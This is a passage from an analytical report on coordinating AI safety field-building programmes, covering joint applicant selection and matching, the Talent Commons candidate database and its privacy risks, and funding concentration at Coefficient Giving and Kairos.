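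A single score also has to suit streams that want different skills. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that streams studying the inner workings of models favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on controlling AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. Separate fellowships probably differ even more in the skills they want.

MATS's formula also reduces the research grade by 40% if an applicant's experience is distant from the streams' work. An applicant with the top research grade of 4 would lose 0.8 points from her total score, while the difference between the worst and best software engineering grades is worth only 0.42. Her experience might be what a different fellowship needs, so programmes that share grades should share the separate parts as well as the total.

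### Choosing participants together

Several fellowships could go further and use a match, in which applicants and programmes rank each other and a computer works out the offers. MATS already uses both sides' rankings to decide its own offers. Suppose two invented fellowships, A and B, have one place each and three applicants:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | B | A | — |
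| Ines | B | A | — |
| Omar | A | B | — |
| Fellowship A | Lena | Ines | Omar |
| Fellowship B | Lena | Omar | Ines |

Without a match, A can make Lena an offer that expires before B decides. She accepts because she might otherwise get nothing, and B takes Omar. Lena and B would each have preferred the other.

In one common kind of match, a computer first sends each applicant to their first choice. B provisionally keeps Lena and rejects Ines, while A provisionally keeps Omar. Ines then tries A, which prefers her and drops Omar. Omar then tries B, which prefers Lena. He has nowhere else to try, so Lena goes to B, Ines goes to A and Omar gets no place. No applicant and fellowship would both prefer each other to the result they got. But A has lost Lena, which gives it a reason to stay out of the match and keep making early offers.

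American hospitals have used a match to fill training posts for new doctors since the early 1950s. They adopted it after competition had led them to make offers earlier and earlier, often long before students finished medical school. The match suits hospitals because new doctors need these posts to practise, and most posts start at the same time each year. The economist Alvin Roth later studied how the system developed.

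AI safety fellowships start in different months, and an applicant can do two in a row, or take a job or start a doctorate instead. A matching system shared by a few small fellowships would leave out most of the offers their applicants were considering. It would also save applicants little time, since programmes would still need forms, tests and interviews to rank them.

A match would be easiest to try where programmes already work together. Some of Astra's mentors from OpenAI and Anthropic take part through fellowships that their companies run with Constellation. These programmes could ask applicants to rank them, then make their offers on the same day.

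Joint selection would also make clerical mistakes more serious, because a single mistake could affect applicants to every programme at once. yeedrag describes three such mistakes in a single season. CHAI told every applicant that they had reached the second stage, then rejected many of them an hour later. MARS sent a rejection email that revealed who else it had rejected. SPAR rejected yeedrag even though two mentors were interested, and reversed the decision only after the mentors got in touch.

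### Which arrangement fits which problem

| Problem | What to try first | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants must answer one offer before they hear about another | A common reply date | The date is too late to fill places that people turn down |
| Applicants repeat similar tests, and referees repeat similar forms | Optional reuse of scores and references | Programmes need different skills, or all reject people on one score |
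| Applicants answer detailed questions before anyone has screened them | A short first form, with detailed questions later | The first form can't identify the people mentors want |
| Applicants enter the same basic facts many times | A common form for those facts, with a limit on applications | Reviewers can't handle the extra applications |
| Programmes compete by making earlier and earlier offers | A match | Important programmes stay out |

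None of these arrangements adds any places, so a field whose mentors are full will turn away just as many good applicants.

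## Sharing information about candidates

Suppose a fellowship turns down Ines because her research proposal is ordinary, though both her referees call her the best project organiser they have worked with. Two weeks later, a bootcamp in the same building advertises for a programme manager. Three months after that, the job is still open. Nobody at the bootcamp has heard of Ines, who has since taken a job at a bank. A common application form wouldn't have helped, because she never applied to the bootcamp.

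Programmes also learn a lot about the people they accept. After three months, a SPAR mentor knows whether a student finishes what she starts, but an employer has to ask. Kairos says in *Head of Talent Operations*, its advert for someone to run its recruitment and referrals, that good matches shouldn't depend on whether someone thinks to ask its co-director, Neav Topaz.

### One list per organisation

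A field-builder originally compiled *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* for a grant application. The list, which was online by April 2025, has about 30 places where an employer might look for candidates. More than 15 are organisations' own records of people, including BlueDot's contact database, GovAI's past fellows and applicants, and the contacts of career advisers such as Successif. The list also includes about 20 Slack workspaces where the employer could post the job.

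Each organisation had good reasons to keep its own records, but an employer who wants to search all of them has to write to each organisation. The same people probably appear in several organisations' records, so nobody knows how many candidates there are. Even the public databases are incomplete. Consultants for Impact, which helps consultants change careers, said that its public database shows only a tenth of the people it supports, and invited employers to ask for the rest.

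In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, Singh (2026) describes searching other organisations' applicant pools for suitable people to invite to Frame, a programme for people who communicate about AI safety. The applicants had already agreed to let AI safety organisations see their details, but Singh, who directs Frame, still had to find the right person at an organisation such as BlueDot, ask for the list, wait for access, search it by hand and copy the best names into Frame's own software. Anyone interested then had to fill in Frame's application form, which included basic questions they had already answered elsewhere.

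Singh spent a weekend building a tool called Refr with the help of AI. Organisations would send each other requests to connect, then search each other's applicants and contact them. Singh wasn't sure it would work in practice and offered the code to anyone who wanted it. Less than two hours after the post was published on 31 August 2026, someone from Kairos replied that Kairos was already piloting something almost identical, called Talent Commons. Another reader asked whether the directory run by High Impact Professionals already met the need.

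Singh lost only a weekend to the duplication. The greater worry is that the director of a field-building organisation, who would be an obvious user of Talent Commons, seems not to have known about it. Even the first cohort of Kairos's own Generator Residency included similar projects. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* reports that Bryan Sukidi was building Talent Commons while Sam Smith wrote software to track hiring rounds and match people to organisations. Harry Waterman was testing a platform to connect fellows with projects suggested by busy experts, and Fernando Smith was building a matching platform for AI security. These tools may end up doing different jobs, but a candidate might have to keep a profile up to date on each.

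### How Talent Commons is meant to work

Talent Commons is a database of people who have taken part in AI safety programmes or applied for jobs. If Ines's fellowship and the bootcamp had both belonged to it, the process would have been roughly as follows:

1. The fellowship signs an agreement about which of its staff may use the system, and Kairos imports its records from Airtable or whatever else it uses.
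2. Ines agrees to share her information, and her record joins those from other organisations.
3. She can look at everything on her profile, add to it, or leave the system at any time.
4. The bootcamp's staff search the records from all the organisations, find Ines and invite her to apply.

Kairos set out most of this in *Contract Software Engineer*, an advert for someone to build the system. The engineer also has to control who can see each piece of information and log how people use it.

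The descriptions are less precise about what a record contains. Sukidi wrote that programmes and hiring rounds produce a lot of useful evidence about thousands of people each year, and that organisations now share it in spreadsheets with a dozen different formats. That evidence could be only a list of who took part in what, or it could include interview scores and mentors' opinions. An organisation thinking of joining should ask which it is, because records with scores and opinions would be more useful to employers but riskier for candidates.

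An organisation considering Talent Commons should also ask who has already joined. The possible users mentioned in Kairos's adverts include MATS, GovAI, Constellation, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Horizon, which places people in policy jobs in Washington. By August, Sukidi was working with only MATS, Constellation and Kairos's own programmes on an early pilot. Kairos has since said it will soon expand Talent Commons from a few American organisations to a much larger group. It wants Talent Commons to become the usual place to look for candidates, and later to support a single application system for research programmes and a way to track programmes' impact.

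There is no good evidence yet on whether Kairos's system for sharing information about candidates works. Kairos's announcement gives no figures for records, searches or hires. The engineer was due to start by the end of July and stay for three to five months, so the software may not be finished until December. Kairos was also still looking for someone to persuade organisations to use the system, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed the application deadline as 25 September.

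The software is probably the cheaper part. At the rates in the advert, the engineer would cost between about $18,000 (three months at 20 hours a week) and $104,000 (five months full-time). The first advert for the Head of Talent Operations offered $170,000 to $230,000 a year, although that person would also have other duties. Good software will make little difference if partners let their records go out of date or keep asking their friends for names.

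Singh argues that organisations have an incentive to share their lists because their purpose is to develop talent. This is true of BlueDot, which can count it as a success if one of its students joins Frame, but less true of two fellowships that want the same people for the same summer. A fellowship that shares the names of its best applicants before they have accepted its offers may lose them. It would be easier to start with applicants it has rejected and fellows who are about to finish.

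### Cheaper ways to pass people on

Programmes can do a lot for rejected applicants without a database. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek suggests that rejection letters could name a few similar programmes that are open or will open soon. Programmes could also tell good applicants when they were rejected only because there were too few places, and other programmes could let these applicants go straight to a second round, such as an interview. Organisations could exchange applications from promising people they had rejected, since many forms already ask applicants for permission to do this.

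Naming other programmes in rejection letters takes perhaps an hour per round. It might have helped the commenter whose rejection from Coefficient Giving included no links to career resources. But the suggestions have to fit the applicant, since recommending BlueDot doesn't help someone who has already finished three of its courses.

Telling applicants that they nearly got in takes just as little effort, but it works only if the organisation is honest. If MATS told every unsuccessful applicant that it was impressed by them, the people its mentors had wanted wouldn't know that they should try again.

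Passing applicants to another programme's second round requires the two programmes to trust each other's judgement. It is most useful when the receiving programme has places to fill. If ARBOx had sent ARENA a list of good applicants it had no room for, some might have filled the places that withdrawals left empty in ARENA's summer round. If the receiving programme is full, a referral can only replace one participant with another.

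A programme could also write a short recommendation for each person it nearly accepted, covering their strengths, their weaknesses and why they didn't get a place. Suppose staff at one fellowship spend 15 minutes writing each of 30 recommendations, and 20 of the 30 people suit a second fellowship. If the second fellowship's staff spend 15 minutes assessing each person, they find the 20 in seven and a half hours. If only 15% of ordinary applicants were good enough, they would have to spend about 33 hours reading 133 applications to find 20.

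In this invented example, the second fellowship saves about 26 hours and the first loses seven and a half, so the first may stop writing recommendations unless the second recommends candidates in return. The second also saves no time if it has to read all its applications anyway, so recommendations are more useful for filling a job or a late vacancy than for an open round.

Arrangements like these are manageable between a few organisations. Three organisations need three agreements for each to share with the others, but 16 would need 120. With a central database, each of the 16 needs just one agreement with whoever runs it. Two or three fellowships that want to exchange good applicants can therefore start with a shared spreadsheet and an email, as long as the applicants consent. A database makes more sense if much of the field wants to take part.

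### When employers can't interpret a record

*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* describes interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety and seven people on the hiring side. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government and healthcare. Most came forward because of an earlier article by the same interviewers, so people who had found the process frustrating may be overrepresented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. The interviews are therefore useful for identifying problems, but they are weaker evidence of how common those problems are.

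One organisation received 670 applications for a single job in special projects. An interviewee said some recruiters spend 30 seconds on a CV, while another estimate was about five minutes per candidate. Reading all 670 would take less than six hours at the first speed and about 56 at the second. Another hiring manager usually found at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready for the next stage. If there was only one job, at least 19 would have to look elsewhere, while other organisations left similar jobs open for months.

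That is a good reason to share information about candidates, but the interviews also show why it might not be enough. Some CVs matched the job description so closely that recruiters doubted they were genuine, and some applicants couldn't talk about the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a seemingly less relevant background did very well. Sharing those CVs would have led other organisations to make the same mistake. Sharing the work trial results would have been far more useful, but candidates have the most reason to worry about that kind of information being shared.

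Three organisations said they struggled to judge credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described checking applicants' values by asking, for example, about the events they had attended, the programmes they had joined and the terms they knew. A hospital operations manager might have none of this background and still be excellent at running a fellowship. If employers can't recognise her ability from her application, a candidate database won't help them do so.

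Search tools could make this worse. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The commenter replied that public health workers constantly have to make decisions with too little information. An employer who believes the stereotype could filter out everyone who has worked in government without reading their applications.

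At least four interviewees suggested ways to make experience easier to compare, such as a guide matching AI safety jobs to similar jobs in other industries. A shared record could help by describing what someone did as well as their job title, since a "head of operations" might manage 200 people or order the office supplies.

Another interviewee recommended the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former route into the American civil service, as a model. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of how well they could write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and work with others. Every federal agency recognised the result, and successful candidates then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. The fellowship served a single employer, the federal government, whereas AI safety organisations would first have to agree on a standard and would also face the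 problems of sharing test scores.

No record will help if an employer is unwilling to take a risk. Seven of the professionals thought AI safety organisations were very cautious about hiring, and some had heard employers say they would rather leave a job empty than fill it with the wrong person. Seven also said they could no longer justify the time they were spending on the move. A referral six months later may be too late for people like them.

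### What could go wrong for candidates

Suppose Omar works for one member of Talent Commons and is quietly looking for a job at another. His manager searches the database for a new colleague and finds Omar's profile. The log would record her search but wouldn't prevent it, because she is allowed to use the system and had a good reason to search. Omar would need a way to hide his profile from his employer.

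GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes a more cautious approach. GovAI may pass on an unsuccessful job applicant's details to a contact it trusts, but only with her explicit consent and only for an opportunity that might suit her. It takes no payment, and asks the other organisation not to add her to a mailing list. GovAI may instead tell her about the opportunity and let her decide whether to apply, so the other organisation learns about her only if she applies. Talent Commons could work similarly if employers searched profiles without names and Kairos forwarded their messages.

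Leaving may be harder than Kairos's promise suggests. If an employer has copied Ines's record into a spreadsheet, deleting her profile won't delete the copy. Talent Beyond Boundaries, a charity that helps refugees find work abroad, has a similar database. According to its *Privacy & Data Protection Policy*, it keeps further information about active candidates in Google Drive, SurveyMonkey, Slack and Salesforce, so removing someone completely could mean searching all of them. Members of Talent Commons should have to delete their copies when a candidate leaves. People in the UK and EU have a legal right to ask for this, with some exceptions. Candidates elsewhere may have to rely more on promises from Kairos and its partners.

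Applicants to a very selective fellowship might also consent to sharing their information only because they are afraid to leave a box unticked. A programme can reduce this pressure by hiding the answer from reviewers, or by asking only after it has made its decision. Talent Beyond Boundaries asks people to agree to its policy when they register, and active candidates sign a separate agreement covering the additional information. A fellowship could similarly ask in its rejection letter whether it may recommend the applicant elsewhere. Fewer people would reply, but those who did would have little to fear from saying no.

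A poor assessment could follow someone from one programme to the next. Lena would lose much of the benefit of applying to several fellowships if each could see that another had rejected her. If she could read her profile, she could correct a wrong date, but not a mentor's opinion that she lacks initiative. Mentors might also write more cautiously if they knew she would read it. One professional in the interview study held back criticism of organisations that might later act as a reference, and mentors who expect to work with a former student could be just as careful.

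It would be safer to share facts and recommendations, with dates, and leave out rejections and low scores. Even then, employers may draw conclusions from what is missing. If a fellowship recommends 27 of its 30 fellows, the other three will look bad. If it can recommend no more than ten, employers can infer much less about the other 20.

A database could also favour people who are already in the field. Someone who has been through four programmes will probably appear in more searches than an equally good newcomer. Because Talent Commons includes job applicants, a newcomer could get a profile after a single unsuccessful application. But if employers start filling jobs from the database without advertising them, she may never get the chance to apply. Members could agree to advertise every job they use the database to fill. The current system of personal referrals also favours insiders, perhaps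 even more, so a database with this rule might still be an improvement.

The last concern is that Kairos would run the database while using it to recruit for its own programmes and jobs. Its Head of Talent Operations is supposed to hire Kairos's staff first, then find jobs for people from its programmes, and also manage Talent Commons. An earlier, AI-written description of the role on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board also included a fund of $1 million to $8 million for career transitions, which the later listing doesn't mention. One person doing all of this could see which of MATS's applicants were most promising, offer them jobs at Kairos, and decide which of the others received grants.

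Access controls offer little protection against the organisation that sets them. Kairos may never misuse its position, and it has a strong reason to make the database work well because its own programmes depend on it. To reduce the risk, Kairos could give someone outside its recruitment team control over access, publish how often its own staff search other members' records, and let members take their data with them if they leave. Members should settle these rules before they join, because negotiating will be harder once everyone relies on the system.

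### How to tell whether it works

One reader of Kairos's announcement worried that it was starting too many projects at once and overestimating how clear the criteria for success were. For Talent Commons, Kairos and its partners could agree on a few measures now:

| What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Hires and programme places that began with a shared record | The employer might have found the person anyway |
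| Time from an employer's search to a first conversation | Fast introductions may be poor ones |
| How well the people hired are doing after a year | Employers may be reluctant to admit a mistake |
| Share of hires who had never been in an AI safety programme | The number may be too small to show a trend |
| People who leave, correct their records or complain | Few complaints may mean that people don't know their rights |

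The first measure is the most important, but employers should also say whether they already knew the person or had expected her to apply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Talent Commons costs $400,000 a year and leads to 80 hires. Each hire would cost $5,000, which is what Kairos pays for referring someone who joins its staff and stays six months. If employers would have found 60 of the 80 anyway, each of the 20 additional hires would cost $20,000. That might still be good value for a job that had been empty for months.

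Kairos could get better evidence by adding people in stages. Among applicants who had narrowly missed places and agreed to share their records, it could randomly choose half to add immediately and add the rest three months later. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second had found a job or programme by then, Kairos would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But people in the first group might be taking jobs that others would have got, so employers should also record how long their vacancies stay open.

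## Dividing the work through funding, takeovers and closures

Shared forms and databases work only if organisations choose to use them. A large funder can divide the work without this voluntary participation, because most programmes can't run without grants. Coefficient Giving's decisions probably affect who does what more than any agreement between programmes, although it doesn't call itself the coordinator of AI safety field-building.

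### How grants steer the field

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, where Asya Bergal works, has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per staff member. The largest grantees she names are MATS, Constellation, BlueDot, LISA, Tarbell, 80,000 Hours, events run by the research organisation FAR.AI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports effective altruism groups. The team also funds Kairos and many university groups. ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal run programmes in LISA's building, so they benefit from its grant even if they have none of their own. The clearest exceptions to this shared source of funding are Anthropic and OpenAI, which run their own fellowships.

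Founders can find out what the team wants to fund from Coefficient Giving's open request for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The team says it has already funded several training programmes in technical alignment research and would still like more, but it thinks other subjects may be relatively neglected, such as information security and the governance of the computing power used to train AI. It also suggests projects, including an online course for software engineers who want to protect advanced models, a retreat for law students and a conference for economists.

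Someone who wants to start a programme but has no fixed idea will probably study that list closely. If five people propose the same security course, the team will see all five applications and can fund one or introduce the applicants to each other. But it expects to make most decisions within three months, so the five could work on the same plan for that long before anyone tells them about the overlap.

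The team also influences where people work. Writing in a personal capacity, Bergal argued that many recent hires at technical and policy organisations could do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. She named Constellation and Kairos as places where a strong hire could matter a lot, and offered to talk to up to 20 undecided readers. She advised applicants to form their own views and not to rely too much on what her team had funded before.

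Other teams at Coefficient Giving have gone further. The AI governance team closed its *Request for Proposals* in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling important gaps. Under that approach, more projects start from the funder's own ideas. The effective giving and careers team describes itself in *Going bigger* as "a coordinator and capacity builder". It has set up a shared Slack workspace and wants to fund a flagship event and tools that several organisations can use, such as impact calculators.

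### What Kairos took over

Kairos shows how grants and takeovers can put much of a field's work in one organisation. It started in mid-2024 and, at its launch, presented itself as the new home for two existing programmes, SPAR and a mentoring scheme for student organisers.

BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, ran the first round of SPAR for 38 participants and 12 researchers, as it reported in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC* (2023). Student groups at Stanford and Georgia Tech helped to organise that round, and by the following spring a small team outside the universities was running the programme, according to SPAR (2024). Kairos took over starting with the spring 2025 round. It said it wanted to strengthen neglected parts of the early-career pipeline, but did not say why the previous team was giving SPAR up.

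The format stayed the same, but SPAR grew from 46 projects in spring 2025 to more than 130 a year later. Kairos managed this with three staff by keeping the cost of each extra participant low. It now thinks it spent too little on things such as computing, and plans to hire more people to support mentors and participants. Interest in AI safety was rising everywhere at the time, so the growth doesn't prove that Kairos ran SPAR better than its predecessors. Nobody has published the comparison needed to show that, which is of what participants achieved before and after the takeover.

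Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project (GCP), which runs three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, in early 2026 after GCP's leaders accepted other jobs. Kairos said it wanted the workshops to continue, but they still paused because it needed to hire someone to lead them. Global Challenges Project (2024) had planned six workshops for 2025, one every two months. At that pace, a pause of three or four months would mean one or two fewer workshops. Kairos later sped up and expected to run six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026.

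When Kairos announced the takeover, it said that GCP cost about as much per participant as SPAR and that its effect on each participant was within an order of magnitude of SPAR's. The effect could be between a tenth of SPAR's and ten times as large. This estimate was enough to justify keeping GCP open for another year, but the range is too wide for a funder to decide which of the two to expand.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, had already funded both organisations. It had given GCP $441,000 (*Global Challenges Project General Support 2024*) and Kairos $886,285 to support university groups (*Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*). Kairos therefore didn't have to persuade a new donor that the workshops were worth keeping. Whether the funder suggested the takeover is not public.

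### What $50 million changed

In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. That is $25 million a year, about a sixth of what the capacity-building team gave in total in 2025. Kairos grew from three staff in January to twelve by September. Even with its target of 18 staff at $200,000 each, pay would come to only $3.6 million a year, so most of the money must be for programmes, events and grants to others. Kairos had already distributed more than $1.4 million to student groups by autumn 2025, and its new special projects team may make grants as well. Kairos has therefore taken over part of the funder's job of deciding who gets money.

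Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving, and Bergal by name, for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. In autumn 2025 it expected to double or triple its staff by 2027. It changed course in February 2026, citing the shortage of generalists, greater confidence in its own abilities and more available funding. These may all be good reasons, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the plan Kairos would have chosen if its funder had preferred it to stay small.

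The plan assumes, in part, that early-career people now become useful much faster. Kairos used to think its best participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. The estimate covers only the people it considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. If Kairos judges promise partly by how quickly people move into the field, that would tend to make the estimate shorter. Pathfinder's expansion depends partly on this estimate, so a funder should ask how Kairos chose the people it covers.

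### When a programme closes

In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It still thought the groups were doing very valuable work. It made the change because organisers benefit from more active support than it could offer, and because it prefers to move small grants elsewhere when it can.

Kairos combined the grants with its mentoring scheme to create Pathfinder. Each group receives an initial $500, and a mentor helps the organiser draft a budget for the rest. Kairos promised to keep funding levels and admission standards similar to before. Groups that aren't legal entities now pay with a card that has a spending limit, so organisers no longer receive the group's money in their own bank accounts and their taxes are simpler. Organisers who don't need a mentor can apply for funding only.

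This is probably the best example of a funder improving the division of labour. One organisation used to judge student groups' budgets while another advised the same kind of group on its plans, and now one team does both. Kairos says Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Some of that increase presumably came from groups that Open Philanthropy was already funding, so not all of it is new activity.

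Nobody replaced the part of Open Philanthropy's old programme that paid undergraduates to run groups part-time, typically at $21 to $27 an hour in the United States. Open Philanthropy stopped these wages at the end of 2024 but continued to pay for food, rooms and retreats. It explained that paying organisers was unusual on campus, and that they already had enough unconventional ideas to defend. When Pathfinder opened, it offered stipends only to some graduate students. Another possible source, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), has also stopped most of its funding for university groups. Undergraduates who need a paid job may therefore have to choose between that job and running a group.

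When a funding programme closes, its grants sometimes continue while its other support ends. CEA's Community Building Grants pay for effective altruism groups in cities and countries. In *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, CEA says that EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, will take over evaluating the grants, while CEA phases out the other support it gave. That support took much of a small team's time, and CEA believes that most of the programme's impact came from the money. If CEA is right, the groups will lose little. But anyone who checks only whether a closed programme's grants continue will miss the loss of other support.

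### Why a funder is well placed to coordinate

The leader of a bootcamp usually learns about a rival when the rival opens applications, after it has hired staff and booked rooms. A funder may have read the rival's plan six months earlier, when it was still easy to change. Funders also see budgets, which rivals rarely show each other, and can decline a proposal that adds too little to what they already fund.

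A funder also has the strongest reason to pay for a merger. Suppose, to use invented figures, that two bootcamps could save $400,000 a year by sharing an office and an admissions team, but merging would cost $300,000 in legal fees, redundancy pay and new software. The bootcamps would have to do all the work of merging, and most of the savings would go to the donor who funds them. If the donor paid the $300,000, the savings would match that amount in nine months.

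Kairos's takeovers are evidence that a funder and a willing organisation can keep useful programmes running. SPAR and GCP needed a new organisation to run them, and university groups needed money and mentoring from a single source. None of the takeovers combined two programmes that did the same job, so they don't show how well that works. Closing one of two healthy rivals would be much harder than these takeovers, since its staff and alumni would have good reason to object.

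A funder may see an overlap and leave it in place. The capacity-building team funds MATS, Constellation and Kairos, all of which now train generalists. BlueDot, another of its largest grantees, already has an incubator, and part of the new grant to Kairos will pay for Kairos Labs. The team may have wanted several attempts at each problem, which would be reasonable where nobody knows what works. A short public explanation would help other founders decide whether there is room for another attempt.

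### Why organisations might not want it to

An organisation that gets most of its income from one funder has a reason not to criticise it. It is hard to establish how often this keeps people quiet, because silence leaves no record. The dispute over undergraduate stipends offers limited evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments that Open Philanthropy was making its spending less effective to look frugal. Another commenter, who knew none of the people involved, thought that Lightcone and the funder's main donor were already in conflict. If so, Habryka had less to lose by speaking out than most organisers. A different reader objected that unpaid roles favour students with family money and suggested stipends based on need.

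One reader of Kairos's announcement also publicly advised it to be ready to dismiss people if it grew too quickly, because it could otherwise become an organisation it didn't know how to steer. Outsiders can make comments like this more easily than grantees can. A funder that wants the same frankness from grantees could pay someone independent to interview them and report their views anonymously. Long grants also help, since an organisation with 20 months of money left can disagree more safely than one with two months left.

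Confidentiality limits what a funder can do with the plans it sees. If two organisations each apply to run a bootcamp in Nairobi and ask the funder to keep their plans private, the funder can't tell either about the other. Even asking "Have you talked to anyone else working in Kenya?" would hint at the other application. The funder could reject one of them, but the rejected founder wouldn't know why and might take the same plan to another donor. The funder could avoid most of this by asking on the application form whether it may share a two-line summary of the plan with other applicants.

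A more serious danger is that everyone acts on the same mistake. When Open Philanthropy decided that stipends for undergraduates weren't worth the harm to a group's reputation, the change applied to every group it funded. It called the decision difficult and said that other funders might disagree. If half the groups had been able to get stipends from another funder, organisers could now compare the two halves. Because the field has only one policy, they have no good way to find out whether it was right.

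MATS shows how easily a sensible judgement can be wrong. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Bergal that he was unsure whether Redwood's approach or MATS's had done more to increase technical safety research. He added that any rule of thumb that would have advised against working on MATS early on had turned out badly. If the field had had only one funder, and it had applied such a rule when MATS was still a student project, MATS might have had nobody else to ask for money.

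### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The worst case for a concentrated field is the sudden loss of a major funder, and this happened in 2022. That February, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and had passed that figure by the summer. On 10 November its whole team resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

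People who had hired staff or left jobs because of a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere. The bankruptcy estate could also try to recover grants that had already arrived. Effective Ventures, which then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, eventually agreed to return about $27 million.

Open Philanthropy invited the fund's grantees to apply for funding, but it couldn't simply replace the money they had lost. It paused most new commitments in the affected areas while it reconsidered its plans, and said it would have to raise its standards. Organisations that had never taken money from FTX could therefore find it harder to get a grant, because they were now competing with the fund's former grantees.

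So the warning about withdrawals was right, though the damage to AI safety did not last. The field's estimated workforce more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, although part of the increase came from better counting. But the grantees of 2022 could turn to a larger funder, whereas Coefficient Giving's grantees would have only smaller ones. If, for illustration, it provided $60 of every $100 in the field and then left, the other funders would have to give two and a half times as much as before to keep everything open.

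Coefficient Giving looks unlikely to withdraw completely while its giving is growing, but smaller exits are common. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which by 2024 was leaving some areas, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund, less than three weeks after the deadline of a *Request for Proposals* on using AI for forecasting and reasoning. It promised to assess the applications it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had originally said.

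Other funders reduce the risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and asks several people to assess applications separately, so a single sceptic can't block a project. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, often to individuals. One helped Marius Hobbhahn start AI safety research in 2022, before he attended MATS and founded Apollo Research. The fund has also received money from Open Philanthropy, so it isn't a fully separate source. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. AI companies pay for some fellowships, but a company could cut its fellowship in a bad year or steer it towards research that suits its business. Even with these other sources, Zurek estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of the money.

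Field-builders' dependence on one team could change soon. In a *Request for Proposals* for new global health funds, Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for billions of dollars that new donors may make available in the coming years. Field-builders will depend less on that team if some of the money goes to AI safety through people who make their own decisions, and more if the new donors ask Coefficient Giving to spend it for them.

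### What to settle before a takeover

Organisations planning a handover should first decide who will run the programme the day after it. GCP's leaders had already moved on, and its workshops stopped while Kairos looked for a successor. A funder could have paid one of the leaders to stay for another three months, or to advise the new director for a few hours a week. Before anyone announces the deal, staff who want to stay should know their pay, their manager and whether they will still be able to make decisions.

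Mentors need the same attention, because nobody can transfer them by contract. Many of SPAR's mentors have full-time jobs elsewhere and supervise projects partly because they like how the programme works. The new owner should ask each mentor whether they plan to continue and what would make them leave. If a third say they joined because of the departing director, the programme could lose a third of its mentors.

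After a takeover, it is usually best to keep the programme's name at first. SPAR and GCP both kept theirs, so past participants didn't have to explain an unfamiliar programme to employers. Kairos plans new branding for its programmes, and could list the old names beside the new ones for a few years. The old and new operators should also agree on which of them may count earlier alumni in its results. Kairos's count of about 80 people in full-time jobs drew on all its historical programme data. A donor comparing Kairos with other organisations would want to know whether the 80 include anyone who finished SPAR before Kairos took over.

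Applicants' records also raise a legal question. Someone who sent her grades and references to a student-run programme in 2023 may not have agreed to let a larger organisation search them when it recruits. The new owner can write to past applicants, explain what it wants to keep and delete the rest. It should also copy the old programme's admissions notes and surveys before anyone closes the old accounts, because without them nobody can tell whether participants do better after the takeover.

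Finally, having one organisation fewer can leave applicants without a second place to ask for help. Before Pathfinder, a student organiser whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could still ask a separate organisation for mentoring. Kairos now decides on both funding and mentoring. It also runs SPAR and GCP, trains generalists, and is building Talent Commons. Lena's student group and her first research project both depended on Kairos. If someone there had formed a poor opinion of her in her first year, it could have counted against her at the next stage. Kairos could prevent this by having different people judge applications to each programme without seeing earlier decisions, and its funder could keep some money for groups that Kairos rejects.

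## Deciding whether to create a coordinating body

Coefficient Giving and Kairos both coordinate other organisations, but neither exists mainly to do so. A body that only coordinates would need an annual budget and some of other organisations' time, so anyone who wants to start one has to show that it would achieve something those organisations can't achieve by talking to each other.

### What people have proposed

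The smallest proposal, in Severin Seehrich's *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see* (2023), is for one person to become an "AGI Safety Coordinator". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The coordinator would find out what everyone in the field was doing, publish it, and help people work out whom to collaborate with, but would have no power to tell anyone what to do. Seehrich also hoped that coordinators would put technical researchers in touch with people in AI policy.

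Some members of AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised newcomers, were already doing something similar. Seehrich thought that newcomers knew about them but that established organisations might not be using them. That would limit how much they could reduce duplication, because a coordinator known only to students can refer them to courses but won't hear from directors about the bootcamps they are planning.

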